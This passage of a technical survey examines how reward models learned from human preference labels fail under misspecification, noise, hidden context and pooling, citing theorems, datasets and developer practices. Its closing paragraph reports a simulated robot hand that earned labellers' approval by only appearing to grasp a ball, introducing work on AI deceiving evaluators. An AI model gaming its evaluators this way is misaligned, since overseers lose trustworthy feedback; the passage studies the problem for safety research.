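where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, and $\kappa$ sets how reliably the person picks better actions. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes this formula finds the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The exact frequencies don't matter. Under the stricter standard, however, the model tolerates only a wrong value of $\kappa$.

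Suppose a person takes the best of three routes 50% of the time, the middle one 10% and the worst 40%, perhaps because the worst route has the clearest signs. With $\kappa = 1$, the observer infers that the best route is worth 1.61 more than the middle one and the worst 1.39 more, which correctly identifies the best route but puts the other two in the wrong order.

The observer can also be wrong about the environment. If it assumes the wrong discount rate, or the wrong probabilities for what happens after an action, neither of these models guarantees even the right optimal policies. The proof assumes so little about the behavioural model that Skalse and Abate expect most new models to have the same weakness. The discounting result surprised them because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

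### How a small error becomes a large one

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slightly wrong assumption can lead to a very wrong reward. They use a measure of distance that is 0 when two rewards put all policies in the same order, 1 when they put them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated. They prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong at all, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

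They explain the result with a journey that has a direct route and a detour through one stop. Suppose the direct route is worth 1, both legs of the detour are worth 0, and the traveller discounts at 0.90. An observer who assumes 0.91 could infer that the first leg is worth 182 and the second −200. At 0.91, the detour is then worth $182 - 0.91 \times 200 = 0$, so this reward explains the traveller's choices perfectly. At the true rate of 0.90, the detour is worth $182 - 180 = 2$, so anyone who acts on the inferred reward will take it.

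Small errors in the observed behaviour can do similar damage. A very weak preference and its exact opposite lead to almost the same choices, so a slight error in how often each choice is observed can reverse the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every behavioural model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model.

These are worst-case results. A single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee, and an observer who expects simple rewards would be unlikely to infer values of 182 and −200. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which combines these results with earlier ones, also cites a 2021 study by Chan and co-authors. They found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in practice, and that more accurate models reduce those errors.

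### What carries over to comparisons of finished responses

The theorems are about people who act step by step, whereas labellers usually compare two finished responses. But a labeller's choice can be treated as a one-step demonstration, where the state is the prompt and the two responses, and the action is picking one of them. The Boltzmann formula then becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\kappa$ multiplying the difference in scores.

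The results on discounting do not apply in this setting, because the theorem excludes environments where actions have no effect on what happens next, and here the episode ends whichever response the labeller picks. This also means the observer cannot be wrong about the dynamics. Knox and co-authors found in 2022 that people who compare short stretches of behaviour seem to judge them more by regret (how far each decision fell short of the best one available) than by summed reward. Two answers to the same prompt share the same best available score, so that score cancels and the regret model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

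The results on noise do carry over. A wrong value of $\kappa$ stretches or shrinks all score differences by the same factor, and a developer can compensate by retuning the KL penalty. Most other errors distort some differences more than others. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but a random 10% of their answers are recorded the wrong way round and the developer doesn't allow for this:

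| True score difference | Better response wins, no errors | Better response wins, 10% reversed | Difference inferred from this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 2.14 |

The inferred differences are in the right order, but the errors shrink a difference of 1 by about a fifth and a difference of 5 by more than half. No setting of the KL penalty can undo this uneven shrinkage. The inferred differences are also inconsistent. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, the first two comparisons imply that A is better than C by 1.55, but the direct comparison implies 1.42. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the reward model can only approximate them.

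If labelling errors depend on what the responses look like, even the learned ranking can be wrong. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 0.3, but labellers unknowingly add 0.5 to the score of the longer one. They will pick the longer answer 55% of the time, and more data will only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that only the order of the scores matters. This is close to Skalse and Abate's weaker standard, under which the Boltzmann model finds the best option whenever people choose it most often. The argument resolves the concern about random errors, at least when a developer only picks the best of several responses, but not the concern about length bias, which changes the order.

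Near-ties are a particular risk. If two responses differ in score by 0.02, labellers prefer the better one only 50.5% of the time, so a small error in the data can reverse their ranking. That would normally matter little, but group-relative policy optimisation rescales each group's scores, so if all the responses in a group are nearly tied, their tiny differences affect training as much as large ones would.

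### Screening, agreement and guidelines

OpenAI was already trying to reduce labelling error before Skalse and Abate published these results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI used a screening test to choose contractors for InstructGPT who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful responses. OpenAI gave the labellers written instructions, asked them to infer what the user wanted, and told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did, which suggests that the model had not just learned the preferences of the people who trained it.

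The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Anthropic had selected the crowdworkers mainly by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that people who write well and hold interesting conversations with a model will also judge its answers well.

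It is hard to tell from such figures how much labelling error there is. Two labellers will agree 73% of the time if each has an 84% chance of picking the better response in every pair (a score difference of about 1.65). They will also agree 73% of the time if 46% of the pairs are obvious and they choose at random on the rest, which calls for a different behavioural model.

Developers have continued to rely on instructions and quality control. Lambert, writing about practice as of 2026, describes how the developer and the data vendor agree on detailed guidelines, covering priorities and corner cases, before labelling starts. A contract of about $500,000 might provide weekly batches of comparisons over six weeks. Developers use the first weeks for calibration and expect to discard a larger share of those batches because of quality problems. This process can uncover a confusing instruction or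 a careless team of labellers, but it is less likely to uncover a bias that the labellers share with the developer's staff.

Lambert also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses to it, a question he credits to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Someone who puts an opinion into a prompt may favour the response that agrees with it. A different judge would reduce that bias but make long conversations impractical to label, since they have to continue in real time.

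### Doubtful pairs and biased judgements

If a labeller must pick one of two almost equal responses, the data record a clear preference where the labeller had almost none. Developers have tried to capture this uncertainty by asking how strong the preference is. According to Lambert, Anthropic's 2022 interface had an eight-point scale from one response to the other, but Anthropic reduced the answers to a simple choice between the two when it trained its reward model. Unlike a five-point scale, an eight-point scale also has no middle option for a tie.

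Meta first used labels of preference strength to set the margins in Llama 2's reward model, and later used them to filter data. For Llama 3, in 2024, it trained on pairs where labellers had marked the chosen response as "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. Filtering removes many choices that were nearly random, but it also changes the behavioural model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a split vote on a pair is evidence that the two responses have close scores. A developer who keeps only clear wins loses that evidence, and the reward model may then exaggerate small differences.

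Biases towards length and style need a different remedy, because they can sway even a confident labeller. Lambert lists several, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, and good openings. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy, where people reward a model for agreeing with them.

One way to correct for style is to include it in the behavioural model. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length alone, the formula becomes

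$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + \lambda\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of a response and $\lambda$ the estimated effect of length. Ignoring the last term then gives a score adjusted for length. In the earlier example, this could recover the shorter answer's true lead of 0.3, provided that length and quality vary separately in the data. But the correction assumes that length has no value of its own. If users like longer answers because they contain more information, the adjustment removes part of what they want. The website used the correction to rank models, and its stated purpose was to separate style from substance, a concern that doesn't depend on any theorem about robustness.

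### Estimating which labels are wrong

Researchers have also changed the training loss to allow for wrong labels. A 2023 variant of direct preference optimisation assumes that a fixed share of labels is reversed, and a 2024 variant adjusts the loss to remove the resulting bias. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object that errors are unlikely to be equally common in every pair. They give each pair its own chance $\varepsilon$ of a reversed label. If $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller prefers the first response, the chance that the data record this preference is

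$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Their method estimates $\varepsilon$ from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model, and the model's implied scores for them. It gives no weight to a pair when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, because the label carries no information. When $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5, it trains the model towards the response labelled as worse. They cite a 2024 finding that a 10% increase in reversed labels can reduce a trained model's win rate by 30%, so the potential benefit is large.

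Very different combinations of preference and error can produce the same data. If labellers favour a response 60% of the time, the true score difference could be 0.41 with no errors or 0.69 with 20% of labels reversed. At an error rate above 50%, the other response could be the better one. Xu and colleagues use features such as length to tell these cases apart, so their method depends on those features predicting mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a related 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer who learns a person's reward and behavioural model together from one stream of data cannot rule out badly wrong answers by looking for the simplest combination.

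Other researchers have replaced the Bradley–Terry model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites several alternatives from 2024 and 2025, which were motivated by the inability of a single score to represent circular preferences. One approach is to predict directly which of two responses people will prefer, then train a language model to win as many of these comparisons as possible. The Bradley–Terry model is still the usual choice in published accounts.

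Developers can also avoid human judgement where a mechanical check is available. Lambert gives two examples: pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, and pairing a poem that follows an instruction with one written without that instruction. The label then depends on how the developer built the pair, so a tired labeller cannot reverse it. This doesn't help with judging qualities such as tact.

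### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Xu and colleagues assume that a labeller has a true preference and that something, such as distraction, corrupts the label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that some labels have no stable preference behind them. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude, and distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

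Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person rated exactly the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

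In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request to sabotage a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in preference training. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes among them are not a share of all labels. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a 36% inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, but more than half of the ratings behind it concern pairs where one prompt really was more harmful than the other. Both datasets also contain numerical ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be easier.

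Their most important claim for reward learning is that the errors don't cancel out. People with above-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the others. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were random error around a shared opinion, the two groups should have had similar averages. However, part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

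Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept the objection that a better model of noise could handle these inconsistencies. If a person prefers one response in 75% of contexts, they consider it reasonable to treat this as a weak preference, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to a score difference of 1.1. Purely random answers are also harmless if enough people give them, because the two responses then come out as tied. But they argue that developers should treat the causes of inconsistency differently, discarding or giving less weight to non-attitudes and rewriting instructions that labellers misunderstand. They say it is still an open question whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

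### Preferences that no score can fit

Even careful labellers with stable preferences can produce data that no reward model fits. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses, where two-thirds of labellers prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. Such a cycle can arise when a developer pools labels from people with different tastes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each majority implies a score difference of 0.69, so the differences around the cycle would add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

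Dong and colleagues ask how this problem depends on the features a reward model uses to describe a response. Let $\bar p$ be the share of labellers who prefer one response to another, $\tilde p_\phi$ the average of that share over all pairs with the same features, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ the share that the reward model predicts. They show that the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly

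$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

The first term is the loss from treating different responses as if they were the same, which richer features reduce. The second is the loss from forcing preferences onto a single scale, which richer features can increase by revealing preference cycles. In experiments with synthetic data and three real datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail.

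Richer features are not harmful in themselves. If they preserve every distinction that the simpler features made, a flexible reward model can still assign the same scores as before, so with unlimited data its lowest achievable loss cannot rise. A higher loss in practice would have to come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the reward model. The result does show that a larger reward model cannot remove all of the error. It also shows that the reply that only the order of scores matters does not apply to preference cycles, because they have no correct order to preserve.

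### Theory and practice on separate paths

Misspecification results and developers' handling of labelling error are a case of *parallel development*. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were selecting labellers, measuring agreement and recording the strength of preferences, and they said their concern was the quality of judgements. Later methods for handling wrong labels draw mainly on statistical research about noisy data, and doubts about whether labels measure preferences come from survey research and psychology. The theorems on discount rates and dynamics have had *no visible effect*, which is reasonable for models trained on single responses.

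Skalse and Abate's results would also have been hard for a developer to use. They show which errors a behavioural model can tolerate, but a developer first has to find out which errors labellers make. That requires asking the same person to judge the same responses more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because the more widely used ones rarely include repeated judgements.

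## Did hidden-context results change whose labels are collected and how they are pooled?

Labellers can disagree without making mistakes, because they want different things. A reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons still gives each response a single score, so the fitting procedure has to settle the disagreement somehow. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (December 2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell worked out how it does so.

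Hidden context here includes who the labeller is, which criterion they applied, facts that only they knew, and momentary lapses of judgement. The same framework therefore covers many of the labelling errors that other theorists study as misspecification.

### What a pooled reward model measures

In their model, a response $y$ is worth $u(y,z)$ to a labeller with hidden context $z$, and the labeller picks whichever response is worth more to them. The reward model never receives $z$. It learns only from $p(y,y')$, the share of comparisons in which $y$ beats $y'$. The average of these shares is the response's Borda count,

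$$B(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} p(y,y')$$

where $n$ is the number of candidate responses to the prompt, and a response counts as beating itself half the time. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda introduced in the 18th century, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

By Theorem 3.1, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses exactly by their Borda counts. At the best fit, changing a single score cannot reduce the loss, so each response's average predicted chance of winning must equal its actual average share of wins. A higher score raises the predicted chance against every rival, so the response with more wins gets the higher score.

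The Borda proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can score each response independently. Real reward models can't do the last of these, so their rankings can be worse than a Borda ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey, describes a proof that a reward model limited to weighted sums of fixed features can rank a response above one that every labeller prefers to it. That proof constructs an example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

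The survey traces the central equation behind Theorem 3.1 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and finds the ranking theorem in nearly its present form in a 2009 paper on voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to preference training and asked whether Borda count is a good way to settle disagreements between labellers.

### A large benefit to a few users

The paper's main example is a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers come from wealthier families and would rather see something else.

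Suppose 80% of users lose 1 from seeing the information, because it wastes a little of their time, and 20% gain 20. The average gain is $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$, so a developer who wants to maximise average benefit should include it. But 80% of comparisons favour the response without it. If the developer compares only these two responses, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the one with the information a score 1.39 lower.

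A weaker KL penalty then magnifies the majority's preference. If the reference model writes both responses equally often, the trained model mentions the grant 20% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but only about once in a million responses at $\beta = 0.1$. Occasional labelling errors do not reverse this preference. If every user chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, based on their own gains and losses, 58% of comparisons would still favour the response that leaves out the grant.

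The reward model goes wrong here because a comparison records only which response a user prefers. A student who gains 20 produces the same label as one who gains 0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that no method can always recover the average from such data. In one population, half the users gain 3 from a response and half lose 1, so the average is a gain of 1. In another, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average is a loss of 1. In both populations, exactly half the users prefer the response to an alternative worth 0. The comparison data are therefore identical, so any method must give the same answer for both populations and be wrong about at least one.

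The identifiability theorems avoid this problem only because they assume all the noise follows one known formula, so a 73% vote has a fixed meaning. With hidden context, a 73% vote could mean that everyone mildly prefers the winning option, or that 73% of people strongly prefer it and the rest strongly prefer the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show in Theorem 3.2 that pooled comparisons can still give the right order. A response's value to a particular labeller is its average value plus a deviation. If the deviations for different responses are independent and follow the same distribution, the reward model ranks responses by average value, except with some unusual distributions. Random misjudgements that affect every response equally would meet this condition. The grant example does not, because the deviations for the grant response are −4.2 for most users and 16.8 for the rest, while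 everyone agrees about the alternative.

Ratings of how much each user valued each response could supply the missing information, since a reward model fitted to them by least squares would learn the average. But Siththaranjan and colleagues have reservations about averages, warning that it could be "quite dangerous" to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. If 1% of users gained 500 from having a chatbot confirm a conspiracy theory and everyone else lost 1, confirming it would have the higher average rating.

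### When most voters agree with the average

The grant example might suggest that the problem is simply majority rule, but pooling can also fail when every majority is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses and three groups of users:

| Response | Value to 60% of users | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
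| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. Each majority therefore prefers the response with the higher average value. The reward model nonetheless ranks B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its loss to A. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Borda count tends to reward broad acceptability in this way, and critics object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

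Taking a vote on each pair before fitting the reward model would change the outcome. The survey notes that many prominent training projects reduce several judgements to the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many pairwise votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. This would put A first, B second and C third, matching the order of their averages. It would not help in the grant example, where the majority votes against the response with the higher average.

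### Near-duplicates and insincere votes

Because a Borda count averages over the responses being compared, it depends on which ones a developer happens to generate. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, so A ranks first. The developer then adds B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone likes a little less than B. A still beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. B loses to A but beats B′ every time, so B now ranks first, with a Borda count of 0.63 to A's 0.57.

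Language models produce many near-duplicate responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. They also sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses scored 0.1 to 0.2. A developer who samples candidates this way will often compare versions of the same answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a 2025 remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer must first decide how to measure similarity.

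The same example shows why labellers might lie. Supporters of A can lower B's score by claiming that the clumsy paraphrase is better than B. If just over a third of them do so, B's Borda count falls below A's and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this point from the voting literature, where this weakness of Borda count is well known.

The incentive is probably weak for contractors, who see the pairs a developer assigns them, do not know how others will vote, and want to keep their jobs. It would be stronger for users of a public chatbot who care about how it answers political questions and can rate as many responses as they like.

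### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores in place of a single one. One version describes the range by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2}}\right)$$

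where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides probability among ten fixed scores. A wide range means that labellers' judgements of the response depend on something the reward model was not given. More data will not necessarily narrow it, because it measures disagreement and not a shortage of labels.

A developer can use the range to be cautious. The risk-averse method judges a response by its 1st percentile, the score it exceeds 99% of the time. Suppose one response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Their 1st percentiles are −1.33 and −0.20, so the method picks the second response despite its lower mean.

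The researchers tested this on data that Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic had asked labellers to choose the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. This criterion is hidden context for a reward model trained on all the data, because the model's input doesn't include it. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as a reward model and gave it 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response. They also measured how often the reward model predicted labellers' choices on the helpfulness data.

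| Training data and method | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Pooled labels, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pooled labels, mean and deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Pooled labels, ten fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

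The reward model trained only on harmless labels nearly always chose the safe response, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than guessing. With pooled labels, the best risk-averse model preferred the jailbroken response in 25 cases, compared with 47 for an ordinary reward model. Without risk aversion, both distributional models, which learn a range of scores, chose the jailbroken response more often than the ordinary model did.

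The method also detected that the pooled data mixed two criteria. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response. For the mean-and-deviation model, this share was 0.89 on helpful labels and 0.77 on harmless labels, but only 0.53 on the pooled data. The ten-score model gave lower figures (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively), so the drop on pooled data is more informative than the exact values.

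The experiment exaggerates the problem in Anthropic's original data. With the original labels, the reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because labellers had mostly judged harmlessness on prompts that asked for something harmful. The researchers therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, which made the criterion impossible to infer. They also did not train a language model against any of the reward models, so it is unknown whether risk aversion would still help once a language model was trained to produce high-scoring responses.

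Risk aversion would also make the wrong choice in the grant example. Even if the reward model learned the distribution perfectly, the grant response would score −1 at the 1st percentile, reflecting the loss to wealthier students, while the alternative would score 0. Risk aversion protects people from responses that harm some of them, but it does not help a minority who would benefit greatly. The researchers also suggest that developers manually inspect the responses with the widest ranges, which might uncover such a minority.

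### Separate reward models

The simplest way to stop a criterion from being hidden is to train a separate reward model for each criterion, and developers did this before the theorem appeared. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot with one model for labellers' preferences and another that predicted whether a response broke a rule. In July 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, explaining that it is hard for one model to do well on both because the two goals can conflict. Meta used the safety score when a prompt was likely to draw an unsafe answer or a response scored poorly on safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

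Using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety lets the developer choose the trade-off between them openly. With pooled labels, the balance depends partly on how many pairs of each kind the developer collected, which may have been an accident of scheduling. But using two models doesn't identify the labellers, so if they disagree about what is safe, the safety model still pools their views.

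Other developers asked for separate ratings of several qualities. Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, from November 2023, has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Nvidia later used a reward model of this type to train Nemotron-4 340B. These practices are *parallel development*, since they came before the paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues and developers adopted them to better control the trade-offs. In 2024, after the paper appeared, Meta moved in the other direction and described a single reward model for Llama 3 that covered different capabilities.

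Academic accounts still describe pooling as normal. Sun, Xu and Wei write in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) that most existing pipelines train a single reward model on aggregated preferences. One of the three works at Meta Superintelligence Labs, but they cite work from 2022 and 2023 and do not describe Meta's own practice.

### Recording who gave each label

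Researchers can study differences between labellers only if a dataset records who they were. Anthropic's 2022 data does not include the labellers' demographic backgrounds. PRISM, published in 2024, has preferences from about 1,500 people in 75 countries and records their age, education, employment and stated values. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, includes comparisons in several languages and information about the people who made them.

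Imai, Heydari and colleagues (*MixDPO*, 2026) used both datasets to test whether averages hide differences between groups. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation, then measured how strongly it favoured the responses each group preferred. The results varied widely by education level, and groups with few comparisons tended to fall below the average. An overall figure weighted by the number of comparisons therefore overstated the model's performance for these groups.

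Their remedy lets the strength of preference vary from one comparison to another, an idea from economists' models of consumer choice. It improved the average across groups on PRISM without needing to know each labeller's group. But the language models were small, and the test measured the probabilities they assigned to existing responses, not whether people in each group preferred the models' new responses.

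Collecting many judgements of the same responses also exposes disagreement. Jiang and colleagues gathered 31,250 annotations, with 25 people judging each example. They found that scores from reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well where people's preferences diverged, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. This is direct evidence that a single score works less well when labellers have different tastes.

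Such data is easy to over-interpret. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. At least two responses won majority approval for 79% of prompts, and the researchers argue that choosing a single winner would discard valid answers. For example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence could refer to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

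But participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-approved responses, so the headline figure does not show that different cultural views influenced their choices. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended a losing response from a coherent local point of view. A reward model also scores the runner-up, so training with a KL penalty does not discard it.

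Recording identities is more useful when the same person makes several comparisons. If labellers split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two opposed camps. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. But if each person judges the pair twice, indifferent people will contradict themselves about half the time, while people in opposed camps rarely will. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per labeller are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then choose, for example, to maximise the average or protect the worst-off group.

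A developer also has to decide whether labellers disagree because they want different things or because some are less reliable. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let the reliability of judgements vary with a person's background but assume that everyone shares the same underlying reward. Someone who consistently prefers the lower-scoring response then counts as a non-expert or even an adversary. In the grant example, this method could treat the low-income students as bad judges for wanting something different from the majority.

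PRISM and Community Alignment are useful for research on hidden context, but they have had *no visible effect* on frontier training. Publishing a dataset is not evidence that a company trains its products on it, and Meta has not publicly confirmed that Community Alignment shaped the reward model for a released product.

### Asking the public about the rules

Developers have also looked beyond their contractors by consulting the public about written rules. In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, reported on an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The two organisations chose principles that had support across different opinion groups, which is a more explicit pooling rule than a reward model provides. Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting principles. In 2024 it also used one principle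 from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, in training Claude 3, so some public input reached a product.

OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world for an August 2025 report on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It compared their judgements of responses with what the document implied, found broad agreement, and changed some passages where they differed. These changes affected the written standard that labellers and AI judges may follow, but the report did not show that OpenAI had changed how it pools comparisons when fitting a reward model.

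Both exercises are *parallel development*. Anthropic's came two months before the paper on hidden context. Both companies wanted the public to have some say in how their models behave, which is a question of legitimacy that would arise even if pooled comparisons recovered average benefit perfectly.

### One standard or many tastes

A developer that has decided how its model should behave could reply that it hires labellers to apply that decision, as a school hires examiners to apply a marking scheme, and that it never aimed to average their tastes. On this view, a labeller who departs from the decision has made an error, and the developer has no reason to weigh their personal preference.

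This reply partly answers the grant example, in which customers judge responses for themselves. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT labellers to infer what the user wanted. A wealthy labeller who tried to do this could still prefer a response that mentioned the grant if the user seemed likely to need it. The benefit to low-income students would then count even if none of them labelled the data.

However, a written standard does not remove hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers who interpret the same instructions differently are in effect applying different criteria. For example, labellers told to avoid harmful answers must each decide whether a frank answer about drugs is harmful, and their backgrounds may influence that decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* adds that writing the standard is itself a way of combining people's views, so the question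 of whose views count then applies to the people who draft it.

The reply is strongest on questions with a clear answer, such as whether code runs or a claim is correct, and weakest on humour, tone and politics, where users differ most and a company may not want to impose a single view.

### Different answers for different users

Personalisation would avoid the need to pool some preferences. A reward model given information about the user could score the grant information highly for a low-income student and slightly negatively for a wealthy one. Fitting a separate reward model for each person would take far too much data, so researchers usually describe each user by a few numbers, estimate those from a handful of comparisons, and share the rest of the reward model among everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents personalisation as an area of research and warns that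 it could reinforce people's existing views.

Sun and colleagues try to infer a new person's preferences from examples supplied together with the responses. They prove that their model can fail when the examples contain only comparisons, even if there are unlimited examples. They also show that adding the time each choice took solves the problem, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. The proof concerns a one-layer network that applies a fixed linear rule to the examples. A more flexible method could in principle succeed without response times, given the identifiability results for a single person who follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

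Commercial chatbots have taken a simpler route. In July 2023, OpenAI introduced custom instructions, which let ChatGPT users describe themselves and how they want it to respond. It later added a memory of earlier conversations. Both features add information about the user to the prompt, so the model can see context that would otherwise be hidden. A student who has mentioned a low family income can then receive grant information without any change to the voting rule, if training has taught the model to use such details. Custom instructions came before the paper, and OpenAI presented them as a convenience for users, so they are also *parallel development*.

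The theorem has had more effect on research. The survey uses it as the starting point for work on better voting rules, and one of the survey's authors is at Google Research. But distributional preference learning has had no visible effect on the published training methods of frontier developers. The reports on InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not discuss which voting rule their reward models apply. Companies have since disclosed less about their labellers.

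## Did partial-observability results change what labellers can see?

A developer who knows exactly who a labeller is and what they want can still learn the wrong lesson from their choices if the labeller did not see what happened. OpenAI ran into this in 2017 while training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that people watching the videos sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball and seemed to hold it. OpenAI added lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the general effect of training on such labels in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

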